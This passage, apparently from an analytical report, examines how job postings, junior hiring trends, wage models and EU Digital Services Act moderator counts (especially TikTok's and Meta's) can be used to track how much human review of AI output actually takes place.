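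Sometimes only the wording of job advertisements changes. *Complement or substitute?* (Mäkelä, Bone and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 30 million postings from 2018 to 2024 in the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand. Jobs that required AI skills were also more likely to ask for analytical thinking, teamwork and resilience. In US companies with more AI jobs, other jobs also asked for such skills more often, but Mäkelä and colleagues acknowledge that these companies may have different needs. The result is also weak evidence about oversight, because AI-written advertisements tend to add general phrases like "analytical thinking".

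Finally, average requirements can rise even when the requirements for each job stay the same. Suppose a company has 60 postings for junior reviewers that ask for one year's experience and 40 for senior reviewers that ask for six. The average is three years. If the company cuts the junior postings to 20, the average rises to 4.3 years. Analysts can detect this by applying the split into mix and content to years of experience instead of oversight content.

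An analyst can test these explanations against other evidence. If the cases have become harder, the duties in the advertisements should also change around the time the company automates the easy cases, for example by mentioning appeals or disputed decisions more often. If employers are being choosier, requirements should also rise for unrelated jobs in the same area and fall again when unemployment does. If workers' profiles show that new reviewers are no more experienced than those hired before, the higher requirement has had little effect.

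### How much managers value human review

Managers say they want people to review AI's work, even when the work is simple. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy between June and August 2026. They asked each manager to imagine a long-term need for extra capacity in entry-level work. About half, chosen at random, read about standardised tasks, such as data maintenance and simple research. The rest read about tasks that require professional judgement, such as interpreting information or preparing individual recommendations.

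Managers in the standardised-task group rated the importance of critical human review of AI's results at 4.32 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was about 0.15 points higher for complex tasks. Task complexity had a larger effect on managers' willingness to use AI instead of hiring an entry-level employee, which averaged 3.21 for standardised tasks and was 0.54 points lower for complex ones.

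The first result is less informative than it looks, because a manager can say that review is important without committing any resources to it. A score of 4.32 is also so close to the maximum that the score for complex tasks could not be much higher. The survey included no question about how much time or money the firm would spend on review.

Managers' hiring expectations give some idea of who would do the reviewing. Before reading the scenario, managers said how they expected AI to affect their firm's hiring over the next two years. Among firms that needed entry-level employees, 31% expected to hire fewer and 5.5% expected to hire more. Among firms that needed experienced employees, 25% expected to hire fewer and 10% expected to hire more. Most firms expected no change. The survey did not support Rost and Stephany's prediction that firms would want more experienced staff, partly to judge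 AI's output.

If these firms review AI's work as carefully as the managers say they want to, the task will fall largely to existing staff and compete with their other work. Job postings could understate this embedded oversight because they would rarely mention it. If the firms don't follow through, the managers' answers could overstate how much oversight takes place.

### How fewer junior staff could mean fewer reviewers later

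Experience requirements can also be an early sign of a future shortage of reviewers. Many people learn to judge work by doing it first. A junior programmer, for example, learns what good code looks like by writing code and making mistakes. If employers give the junior work to AI and advertise only for experienced staff, fewer people will get that practice.

Gan sets out a simple model of the delay:

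senior evaluators next year = (1 − d) × senior evaluators this year + p × entrants L years ago

Here d is the share of senior evaluators who leave each year, L is the number of years a newcomer takes to become one, and p is the fraction of newcomers who do. In the long run, the number of senior evaluators settles at p × entrants ÷ d.

Suppose a profession has 1,000 senior evaluators and 3.3% of them leave each year, the rate in Gan's illustration. To stay the same size, the group needs 33 people to become senior each year. If the number of entrants to the profession falls by 20% in 2022 and stays at that level, and it takes ten years to become senior, the number of senior evaluators stays at 1,000 until about 2032. After that, only about 26 people become senior each year. The number of senior evaluators falls to about 969 after five more years and eventually approaches 800. The first half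 of that decline takes about 21 years.

A temporary fall in entry does much less damage. If the number of entrants recovers after four years, the number of senior evaluators falls to about 975 and then slowly recovers. The length of the fall therefore matters more than a few percentage points in its size.

Assuming delays of 6, 10 or 15 years, Gan calculates that a shortage of junior practice that began in 2022 would start to affect the number of senior evaluators in about 2028, 2032 or 2037. The calculation does not forecast how large the decline would be.

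The remaining evaluators may also be less skilled. In Gan's model, skill fades without practice, and total capacity is the number of senior evaluators multiplied by their average skill. If both fall by 10%, capacity falls by 19%, but a headcount would show only the 10% fall in evaluators.

The link between practice and skill is the most doubtful part of Gan's argument. Gan notes that economists have built models without it. Ide and Talamàs assume that each person has a fixed amount of knowledge, so automating junior work does not reduce the future supply of experts in their model. In a model by Garicano, people invest in knowledge separately from doing the work, and automating routine problems may even make expertise more worth acquiring. Junior staff might also learn judgement by reviewing AI's work from the start. Nobody can test Gan's prediction yet, because people who started junior jobs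 after 2022 have not had time to become senior.

The model applies best to work such as code review, which usually requires years of practice. It fits content moderation less well, because moderators start reviewing as soon as they are trained. But where employers promote moderators to specialist jobs, as TikTok does, having fewer moderators now could reduce the number of specialists later.

### Evidence on junior employment

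The first step in the model, a fall in junior employment, has considerable support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues updated their study of US payrolls in August 2026, using data up to June on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Since November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment of this age group in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025.

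The researchers found no comparable gap among experienced workers. The gap among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring rather than more departures. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in occupations where they mostly use it as an aid.

Hosseini and Lichtinger compared companies instead of occupations. Their data cover about 65 million US workers at more than 280,000 companies from 2015 to 2025. They counted a company as having adopted generative AI if it had advertised for someone to integrate the technology into its work or operate it there. By March 2025, 10,433 companies had done so. These companies made up 3.7% of those in the sample but had about 16% of the jobs.

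Junior employment followed a similar path at both groups of companies until the end of 2022. Within six quarters, it then fell by about 9% at the adopters relative to the others. The trend in senior employment did not change. Junior staff at the adopters became less likely to leave, but hiring fell by much more. Promotions rose slightly, which is good for the supply of senior staff but explains little of the fall in junior employment.

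Because the two studies use different data and definitions, a flaw in one data set is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Both studies also fit Borri and colleagues' finding of no significant effect on senior jobs. None of this proves that AI is the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early, descriptive indicators. The gap they find shrinks when they control for an occupation's education requirements. It is also larger in their payroll data than in national surveys, and the payroll data overrepresent big companies and exposed occupations.

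Junior employment in the company study also began to fall oddly early, in the first quarter of 2023. ChatGPT had been released only months before, and few companies could have automated much by then. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. If those expectations were too high, the decline may be temporary.

### Null results and economic explanations

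Several researchers have looked for an effect on young workers and found little or none. Gan compared US workers aged 22 to 30 with those aged 35 to 64 and found that the younger group's employment did not worsen after 2022 in occupations with more execution or more tasks that AI can do. The test could have detected a change of about 0.8 percentage points in the employment rate. But it leaves out people outside the labour force and those who never got into the occupation, so it would miss much of a hiring freeze.

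Fairlie and Wu, whom Rost and Stephany cite, found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent US college graduates. That result has a similar limitation, because a graduate who takes a job in a shop is employed but isn't learning to review code. Evidence from Denmark is harder to dismiss. Humlum and Vestergaard linked a survey of chatbot use to official employment records and concluded that AI adoption was not the main reason for the decline in early-career employment there. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* also reports their finding that chatbots had almost no effect on individual earnings or hours.

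A general economic slowdown can look like a loss of junior jobs in particular. Suppose a company hires 25 people aged 22 every year and nobody leaves. It always has 100 employees aged 22 to 25. If it freezes all hiring for a year, everyone gets a year older and the group shrinks to 75, while the number of older employees grows. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that this may explain some estimates of junior job losses. They found that US postings for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations have fallen roughly in parallel since the spring of 2022.

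Ando and colleagues reached a similar result using job postings from 110 economies. Postings for exposed occupations fell relative to others after ChatGPT's release, but junior postings did not fall significantly more than senior ones. Westby and colleagues, however, found that junior software vacancies fell relative to senior ones, and that the remaining junior jobs required more experience. Rost and Stephany, who summarise both studies, consider the question unresolved.

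In Germany, Arntz and colleagues consider the recession the main cause of the decline among young workers. The link between the decline and AI exposure was no longer significant once they accounted for the recession and remote work. Lambert and Schindler also found that accounting for remote work weakened AI's apparent effect. The managers' survey suggests how the effects of recession and AI can be confused. Of the firms whose revenue was falling and was likely to keep falling, 42% expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% of firms with neither sustained growth nor sustained decline. Struggling firms may turn to AI to save money, or their managers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

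As for interest rates, Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the US gap was still widening in mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested whether junior employment at companies that had adopted AI responds differently to unexpected changes in monetary policy, and found no evidence that it does. AI probably accounts for part of the decline in junior hiring in the US, but the size of its share is uncertain and may be close to zero in some other countries.

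A missing junior hire has the same effect on the supply of reviewers whatever the cause, but the cause affects how long the shortage will last. Tracking should therefore cover the number of people entering the jobs from which reviewers come, such as junior programming for code review, as well as the number of reviewers. Job postings can help, but labels such as "junior" are a poor guide. Of the 9.4 million Lightcast postings, 7% were labelled "junior", while 87% were counted as intermediate because they had no clear wording about seniority. It is better to count the postings that ask for no more than a year's experience, and to check in workers' profiles whether employers actually hire beginners for those jobs.

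## Reading wages

Reviewers' pay is not a reliable sign of whether human oversight is being lost. Pay may fall because AI has replaced the reviewers' judgement, which gives the employer less reason to pay them well, or because AI has made the job easy enough for many more people to do. It may rise because the rest of the process now waits for a human decision, or because the employer has dismissed its junior reviewers and only the better-paid senior ones remain.

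### Pay and staff numbers together

*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes two US jobs that computers changed in opposite ways over about four decades. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, which left accounting clerks with the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people qualified for the job, so wages rose by 39% while employment fell by 32%. For inventory clerks, scanners and inventory systems took over the tracking and pricing calculations that used to require training. More people could do what remained, and wages fell by 13% while employment grew by 175%.

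The two economists found the same pattern across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. When a job came to require more expertise, pay tended to rise and employment to fall. When a job gained or lost tasks, pay and employment tended to move in the same direction. An analyst can therefore narrow down the causes of a wage trend by looking at staff numbers as well:

| | Staff numbers rise | Staff numbers fall |
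|---|---|---|
| Pay rises | Employers need more checking than they can easily hire for | The job requires more expertise, or only senior staff remain |
| Pay falls | More people can do the job | Employers need fewer people, perhaps because of AI |

This is only a rough guide, because several of these things can happen at once. The bottom left cell is also less reassuring than it looks. If a moderation tool starts highlighting the rule each video probably breaks, the company can hire more moderators, with less training and at lower pay, but each may be deciding less than before.

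### Why pay can rise as AI takes over tasks

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) gives the best-developed argument for rising pay. (Joshua Gans is a different economist from Gan, who scored tasks for execution and evaluation.) The O-ring was the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In an O-ring job, one badly done task can spoil the whole output, so the qualities of the tasks multiply instead of adding up.

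Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the model step by step. A worker has h hours to divide among n tasks, and the quality of each task is a times the hours spent on it. With the time divided equally:

output before automation = (a × h ÷ n)ⁿ

The employer then automates k of the tasks, and the machine does each of them at quality θ. The worker divides the same hours among the tasks that are left:

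output after automation = θᵏ × (a × h ÷ (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a reviewer has eight hours and four tasks: reading the case, finding the relevant rule, deciding, and writing up the reasons. If a is 0.5, spending two hours on each task gives a quality of 1 on each and an output of 1. Now a machine takes over the reading at a quality of 1. The reviewer can spend 2 hours 40 minutes on each of the other tasks, which raises their quality to 1.33 and output to about 2.37. Output would still rise if the machine read less well than the reviewer, as long as its quality was above about 0.42, because the extra time on the other tasks would make up for the weaker reading.

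If machines take over everything except the decision, the reviewer can spend all eight hours on it, which brings both its quality and the output to 4. If a machine also made the decision, at a quality of 1, output would drop back to 1. The reviewer therefore quadruples the output while doing only one task in four. That task is the *bottleneck*, the step that limits everything else, so the employer has good reason to pay well for it.

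The employer also has more reason than ever to automate the last task. Imas points out that a company still needs the worker after automating one task out of twenty, but not after automating the last one. If 100 reviewers cost $60,000 a year each, automating their last task could save up to $6 million a year, and every pay rise increases the saving. A reader commenting on Imas's article concluded that such jobs would disappear abruptly after the workers had become more and more valuable.

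Pay may therefore rise until shortly before the job disappears, though it doesn't have to. In the example, suppose the machine's decision quality improves from 1 to 3. Output would then be 3 without the reviewer and 4 with them, so the employer would have much less to lose by dismissing them. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, accepts that the effect on wages becomes less predictable once full automation is credible. The worker may be contributing more than ever, but the employer's alternative to keeping them has improved.

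Higher pay doesn't mean more reviewers. If each reviewer can handle four times as many cases and the number of cases stays the same, the employer needs only a quarter as many reviewers.

The argument has a more basic weakness when applied to oversight, because the model assumes that output is worthless if nobody does the last task. A real company can often skip a check and still sell the output, especially if the errors come to light much later or harm someone other than the customer. The reviewer is then not a bottleneck, and pay may stay low even if the output badly needs checking. The model fits better where a law or contract requires a person to approve each decision, although approving everything unread would satisfy many such rules.

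Pay can also rise because a job has become less attractive. In the model in *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans 2026), work loses some of its meaning for people once a machine could do it, and employers may have to pay more to make up for that. A rise in reviewers' pay could then be a sign that they have become more replaceable.

### Average pay and the wage bill

The most ordinary explanation for rising average pay is a change in who is on the payroll. Suppose a company employs 80 junior reviewers at $20 an hour and 20 senior ones at $50, for an average of $26. If it dismisses 40 of the juniors, the average rises to $30 without anyone getting a raise.

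| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior reviewers at $20 | 80 | 40 | −50% |
| Senior reviewers at $50 | 20 | 20 | 0% |
| All reviewers | 100 | 60 | −40% |
| Average hourly pay | $26 | $30 | +15% |
| Wage bill per hour | $2,600 | $1,800 | −31% |

Average pay can rise even when employers cut wages. If the remaining juniors' pay fell to $18, the average would still be $28.67, 10% higher than before. To avoid this, the analyst can calculate average pay separately for each job level and weight each level by its original share of staff. This gives 0.8 × $18 + 0.2 × $50 = $24.40, a fall of about 6% from $26.

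This works only if the levels keep the same meaning. If the company promotes ten juniors to a senior grade that pays them $30, average senior pay falls from $50 to $43.33, although no one's pay has gone down. Defining levels by duties is safer than defining them by job titles. The analyst should also compare reviewers' pay with pay for other jobs at the same employer, since inflation and general raises affect both.

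The wage bill, or total pay for all reviewers, is a better indicator than average pay of how much an employer spends on human checking. For accounting clerks, a 39% rise in wages and a 32% fall in employment imply a wage bill about 5% lower (1.39 × 0.68 ≈ 0.95). For inventory clerks, the wage bill more than doubled even though wages fell. The gap between average and total pay could become much wider. In the theoretical model of *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), average pay in the remaining human jobs can stay steady or even grow without limit while total pay collapses.

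It also helps to compare the wage bill with what the employer spends on machines. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, find that wages can rise while labour's share of income falls, and attribute 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to that falling share. Chan and colleagues propose tracking the share of AI companies' research spending that goes to capital, such as computing power, instead of people. An analyst could calculate the same share for a moderation department if the company disclosed what it spends on automated detection.

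However, a stable wage bill does not guarantee stable oversight. The company in the example could spend the same $2,600 an hour on 52 senior reviewers and no juniors. It would have more expertise but barely half as many people to get through the queue. Moving the work to a country with lower wages creates the opposite error, because the bill falls even if the amount of checking does not. Gans (2026), in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, adds that two jobs with the same payroll can differ in the time people work and in the mix of tasks they do. The wage bill is therefore most useful alongside staff numbers and hours.

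### Gan's wage regression

Changes in who remains employed may also explain an odd result in Gan's study. Gan reran the 2019–2025 employment analysis using growth in each occupation's average wage instead of employment growth. The regression covers 281 white-collar occupations and controls for how many of their tasks AI can do, how routine the work is and how sensitive the industry is to interest rates.

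In occupations with more execution, average wages grew faster but employment grew more slowly. For every 0.1 increase in the execution score, wage growth over the six years was about 1% higher and employment growth about 7% lower. The share of tasks that AI can do had no significant association with wages.

The wage result could mean that employers have come to value judgement less and production more, but Gan gives several other possible explanations. The lower-paid people who do execution work may have left first, as in the example of the junior reviewers. The remaining work may have become more demanding, the mix of tasks may have changed, or people who can still do the execution may have become scarce enough to be paid more. Average wages cannot separate these explanations. The wage regression also doesn't control for broad occupational family, and adding that control made most of Gan's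 employment result disappear.

Pay may also be slow to react. Gan cites a study of US payroll data by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that employers had adjusted employment rather than pay for young workers in jobs exposed to AI. An analyst who waited for reviewers' wages to fall could miss a large drop in hiring.

### Posted pay and received pay

Companies rarely publish their payrolls, so analysts often rely on the pay stated in job postings. Borri and colleagues, for example, found no fall in advertised wages at companies whose postings were growing more slowly. These figures cover only new jobs whose postings state pay.

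Most advertisements for AI training work state a pay rate. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* counts 3,988 open roles that stated an hourly rate on 4 December 2026. The same site's *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* lists 4,968 open roles a day later, so about 80% stated a rate. For coding roles the share was 85%, according to the site's *AI Training Coding Jobs*. These platforms recruit people for separate projects at an hourly rate, so they have a reason to advertise it. The shares may be quite different for salaried reviewers.

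Pay-transparency laws, which require employers to state pay in their postings, raise the share of postings that do so and change the mix of jobs among them. Colorado has had such a law since 2021, and California and Washington since 2023. Suppose a state has 70 postings for contract moderators at $20 an hour and 30 for in-house reviewers at $35. Before the law, 60 of the contract postings state pay but only six of the in-house ones do, and the average stated wage is $21.36. After the law, all 100 postings state pay and the average is $24.50. Posted pay appears to have risen by 15%, although no employer has changed its offer.

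The simplest correction is to compare pay for the same job level within each employer that stated pay both before and after the law. Wide pay ranges make this harder. The newsletter Breaking Even This Week gave generalists' pay at DataAnnotation, a platform for AI training work, as $20 to $50 an hour in April 2026, and the midpoint of $35 may be far from what a typical worker gets.

Workers can also receive much less than the posted rate suggests. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), describes a content marketer, given the pseudonym Katya, who lost her work to ChatGPT. An advertisement for copywriting work from $45 an hour led her to Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers. Mercor paused her project after two days and then cancelled it. A data set of postings would record the same $45 an hour whether the work lasted two eight-hour days, which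 would pay $720 at that rate, or a full-time year, which would pay about $90,000.

Unpaid time lowers the real rate as well. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* includes waiting for work and unpaid training among the problems that US data workers face. The correction is straightforward if the hours are known:

received pay per hour = posted rate × paid hours ÷ (paid hours + unpaid hours)

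A worker who is paid $45 an hour for 20 hours but spends another ten unpaid hours waiting and training earns $30 an hour overall. If a platform keeps its posted rate but offers less work, workers' pay falls while the postings stay the same. Bank records, tax data or a survey of workers would reveal the difference.

### Generalist and specialist data raters

People who rate and label AI training data are a useful test because their pay varies so much. HireArt, a recruitment company, compiled figures from more than 150 sources, including a survey of workers, job postings and its own records. According to *AI model training needs are changing*, entry-level generalists in the US earned $12.50 to $15.50 an hour in HireArt's 2025 data, while highly skilled experts earned more than $100. Pay in engineering and law ranged from $80 to more than $150.

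More recent figures show a similar split. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* puts the bottom quarter of US trainer pay at $18.50 to $21 an hour in early 2026 and the top tenth at $100 or more. In early December 2026, the median advertised rate on AITraining.jobs was $50 for all roles and $90 for mathematics and science roles open to US residents. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys.

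These figures cannot be joined into a trend, because each source covers different workers. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, AITraining.jobs found a median rate of $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. A data set that added one of these platforms and lost the other would show a large change in pay. HireArt reports that generalists who work on site tend to earn more than remote ones, so a move to remote work could also lower the average.

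Comparisons within one company are more informative. In November 2025, Business Insider reported that Mercor was paying $16 an hour on one project, while some of its contractors had earned as much as $60 on others. One contractor said that the company had replaced a project with a similar one that paid $10 an hour less. Around the same time, Scale AI, a competitor, cut a team of contractors who did generalist work. Lower pay and fewer staff suggest that these companies needed generalists less. But the evidence is a handful of contractors' accounts, and the supply of workers may also have grown. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and new graduates with advanced degrees turning to this kind of work.

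High pay for specialists shows that AI developers currently need expert judgement and have trouble getting enough of it. It is weaker evidence that human oversight will last. Katya's project involved writing questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for what made an answer ideal. Writing the answers is an execution task. The criteria record human judgement, but AI companies pay for them so they can create tests for work that has no objective measure of quality, such as a financial analysis. If a machine can later apply those tests, the specialists' work will have made some future reviewers unnecessary. Their pay also doesn't show whether anyone checks the finished model's output once a law firm or hospital starts using it.

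### Radiologists

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, are the standard example of workers who could benefit under the bottleneck argument. Imas counts more than 870 radiology AI tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration and argues that they assist radiologists without replacing them. Gans suggests that a radiologist who no longer has to do routine triage can spend more time on difficult diagnoses. On this view, pay should rise as the tools improve, at least until hospitals can do without radiologists.

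Neither Gans nor Imas gives any pay figures for radiologists, so the case illustrates the theory but does not yet test it. Even a rise in pay would not settle whether the theory is right. Radiologists train for many years, so their number can't grow quickly when hospitals order more scans, and their pay could rise for that reason alone, with or without AI. By contrast, a platform can recruit thousands of new generalist data raters in weeks. The same increase in demand for checking could therefore raise radiologists' pay substantially and leave generalist raters' pay almost unchanged.

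A fair test would compare radiologists with doctors in specialties that take as long to train for but use AI less. It would track pay at a fixed level of seniority, along with the number of radiologists and scans. If radiologists' pay rose faster than the other doctors' in hospitals that adopted AI early, and scan volumes there grew no faster than elsewhere, that would support the bottleneck argument.

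Even then, the pay rise might not be for overseeing AI. Gans describes two ways a hospital could reorganise the work once AI reads images. It could have one doctor both consult with other physicians and monitor the AI model, or it could have a senior clinician do the consultations and hire a separate specialist to monitor the model. Under the second arrangement, the radiologist's salary would mostly reflect the value of consultation, so an analyst interested in oversight would need to find out what the specialist earns.

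## Testing the method on content moderators

Content moderation is the best oversight function for testing these methods, because large platforms in the European Union have to publish how many people do it. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report twice a year how many moderators they have for each official EU language. They must also report figures on automated moderation. An analyst can therefore estimate a platform's moderation staff from job postings and compare the estimate with the published number.

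*Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* (Virkkunen, 2025) explains that platforms must moderate diligently but that the DSA has no specific rules on resources. A platform can therefore report a large cut in moderators without having broken a staffing rule.

The counts also cover more than the oversight of AI. In its report for the last quarter of 2023, TikTok lists four duties for its moderators: reviewing appeals, users' reports, videos that have become popular, and content flagged by its automated systems. A moderator who hears an appeal against an automated removal is checking a decision made by AI, while one who looks into a user's report is mainly checking another user. The published totals don't separate these two kinds of work.

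### What platforms must report

Platforms counted their moderators very differently at first. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) describes how X reported all 2,294 of its moderators worldwide and listed every one as an English speaker. Google warned against adding up its figures for different languages, and LinkedIn left out English.

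The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets a common template for data from 1 July 2025 onwards. A platform must separately report the moderators it employs directly and those who work for outside contractors, which is valuable because posting data misses outsourcing. The total is in full-time equivalents, so two people who each work half-time count as one. For each language, the platform reports how many moderators have at least level B2, roughly upper intermediate. Someone who speaks German, French and English counts once in each language but only once in the total. The platform must also explain how it calculated the numbers.

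The first reports in this format came out in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checked the reports of eight platforms and found mistakes. X listed slightly more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total. TikTok used country codes instead of language codes for seven of the 24 languages. It filed Irish under "ie" instead of "ga", for example, so a program looking up "ga" would find nothing.

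### TikTok's moderators

TikTok's reports show a steep decline in its number of content moderators. The highest count in the table below, 6,354, appeared in October 2024 but covers the first half of that year (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*). TikTok had reported slightly fewer, 6,287, for the end of 2023. The Star's *TikTok reaches 159 million monthly active users in Europe* (2025) gives the next count, 5,807. The latest is 3,738, which is 64 more than in the previous half-year, according to the trade news site Social Media Today.

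| Period | EU moderators | EU users (millions) | Moderators per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 6,354 | 150 | 42.4 |
| July–December 2024 | 5,807 | 159 | 36.5 |
| January–June 2025 | about 4,650 | 169 | about 27.5 |
| July–December 2025 | 3,674 | 178 | 20.6 |
| January–June 2026 | 3,738 | 189 | 19.8 |

The count for early 2025 is an estimate from Social Media Today's report that moderation staff had fallen by 26% since September 2023. It is based on the assumption that the number in September 2023 was the same as in December. The count for late 2025 is the latest figure minus the reported increase.

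In two years the number of moderators fell by 41% while the number of users grew by 26%, so moderators per million users fell by more than half. In the latest half-year the number of moderators rose by 1.7%, but the number of users rose by about 6%, so the ratio fell again. An analyst who saw TikTok hiring moderators in early 2026 might have concluded that oversight was recovering.

Part of the decline may come from the new template, which requires TikTok to report full-time equivalents instead of "people dedicated to the moderation of content". The number fell by about 980 between the first and second halves of 2025, when the method changed. The new method could explain that whole drop only if the average moderator counted as 0.79 of a full-time job, which is possible if many of them work part-time or also moderate for other regions. But the number had already fallen by about 1,700 in the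 year before the template took effect, so most of the decline can't be due to it. Even if nobody left when the method changed, the ratio would have dropped from 42 to about 25 by early 2026. TikTok's explanation of its method is the first thing to read before using the series.

The number of users is only a rough measure of how much there is to moderate. The ratio is a reasonable guide within one platform, provided that people's habits don't change much, but it means very little for comparing platforms. Trujillo and colleagues found that in the second half of 2025, Pinterest recorded about two moderation decisions per user in the EU's public database, TikTok about one, and LinkedIn 0.003.

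### Removals without human review

TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, and Social Media Today reports that 94.1% of the removals involved no human review. Two years earlier, automation removed 80% of the videos that broke the rules, according to TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2024).

Even when the automated share rises, moderators can have as many removals to handle as before if the total grows enough. In early 2024 TikTok removed about 22 million items. If the 80% automated share applied to all of them, people had a part in about 4.4 million removals. In early 2026 they had a part in 5.9% of 104 million, or about 6.1 million. The two totals are not really comparable because, according to Global Dating Insights, TikTok began including comments in the second half of 2025, and deleting a comment presumably takes less time than judging a video. However,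 TikTok now has far fewer moderators to handle the removals.

The 94.1% is also a share of removals, but moderators spend most of their time on items they leave up. The London moderators Gebrekidan interviewed had a target of 172 videos an hour. At that speed, 3,738 full-time moderators working 30 hours a week could check about 500 million items in six months, or about 80 for every item that people helped to remove. This is an upper limit because many moderators do slower work, but it shows that the removal figures cover only a small part of the checking.

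The published accuracy figures need similar care. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of that year. For the second half, the first under the new template, Trujillo and colleagues list an accuracy of 91.8%, a precision of 97.6% and a recall of 93.8%. The drop in accuracy probably reflects a change in definition rather than a tenfold rise in the error rate. In 2023, TikTok defined accuracy as the share of enforcement decisions that it did not later overturn, and the new template requires a different measure.

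The recall of 93.8% is identical to the share of violating content that TikTok's systems dealt with in that half-year without human review, as reported by Social Media Today. This suggests that TikTok counts a violation as missed by its systems only if a person later finds it. The accuracy figure fits the same explanation. If the calculation left out everything that TikTok rightly left up, accuracy would be:

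1 ÷ (1 ÷ precision + 1 ÷ recall − 1) = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ 0.976 + 1 ÷ 0.938 − 1) ≈ 0.917

That is within rounding error of the published 0.918. If this is how TikTok calculates recall, a violating video that nobody catches does not lower it. Cutting moderators could even raise the published recall, because fewer people would find the videos that the systems miss.

### Meta's replacement of human review

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is making a similar change, separate from its automation of product risk review. In 2026 it replaced about half of its requests for human review with language models, and it aims to replace more than 90% for some content. Staff say that teams have been depleted. Meta responds that its systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people.

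Automated systems were already doing much of this work. According to Meta's February 2025 report, as cited in INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*, they made 72% of Facebook's hate speech removals and 89% of Instagram's without human review. Language models are now taking over cases that Meta would otherwise have sent to a person, which are presumably the less obvious ones.

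Meta's figure of 13% fewer mistakes is a fair comparison of models and people only if both judged the same cases and someone else decided who was right. Suppose people get 5% of easy cases wrong and 15% of hard ones, and handle equal numbers of each, so their average error rate is 10%. A language model that handles only easy cases and gets 8.7% of them wrong makes 13% fewer mistakes than people do on average, but far more than people would on the same cases.

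Even a fair comparison would not show who finds the remaining mistakes. If the teams that lost staff also handle appeals and audit the models, Meta could have a lower error rate but be less able to notice when it rises.

Meta's moderator counts will be a useful check on the staff's accounts, but they are harder to use than TikTok's. Facebook and Instagram share the same moderators, so adding the two platforms' totals would count everyone twice. The number of review requests can also halve before any moderators leave, which would give each moderator more time per case. That extra time would disappear if the number of moderators then halved too.

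### What totals hide

TikTok's total number of moderators rose by 67 in the first half of 2024. Over the same period, Kroet reports that the number of English-language moderators fell from 2,334 to 1,498, German from 837 to 597 and French from 650 to 634, a combined loss of 1,092. The number of moderators with no assigned language, who review things like photos and profiles, rose by 1,095. Because the two figures are so close, TikTok probably moved or relabelled many of the same people. If they really stopped reviewing speech and text, TikTok lost a good deal of its capacity to judge context in its largest languages even though its total rose.

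The opposite happened in the next half-year. The total fell by 547, but Estonian moderators increased from 6 to 17 and Croatian ones from 8 to 29, judging by the figures from Kroet and INACH.

*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares six companies' moderator counts from 2023 and 2024 with the amount of content in each language. The researchers estimated the amount of content by identifying the languages of 375 million posts on X and about 26,000 randomly chosen YouTube videos. On X, Italian and Bulgarian had similar numbers of moderators, although there were 78 times as many posts in Italian. Relative to the amount of content, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had only 7–9% as many moderators as English. Moderators were spread more evenly on YouTube, where most EU languages had more moderators relative to content than English did.

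The study also estimates that there is no moderator for the national language of about 16 million EU users on X, 8 million on LinkedIn and 7 million on Snapchat. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers assumed a platform had no moderators for any EU language it did not report. LinkedIn's omission of English in 2023 shows that this assumption isn't always true.

Counts of moderators by language also have a break in 2025, when the reporting format changed. INACH lists 212 English-language reviewers at Meta in the old format. In the new one, Meta reported that all its moderators are proficient in English, and Trujillo and colleagues note that only 4% of them work exclusively in it. A chart that joined the two series would show an enormous increase in English moderation solely because the question had changed. The new figures count everyone able to work in a language,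 while the old ones are closer to a count of those assigned to it.

### Designing a back-test

A back-test applies a method to past data for which the answer is known. Here, the analyst would estimate changes in moderation staff from job postings and check the estimates against the DSA counts. Researchers have checked the counts against the volume of content and against other official records, but nobody appears to have published a comparison with hiring.

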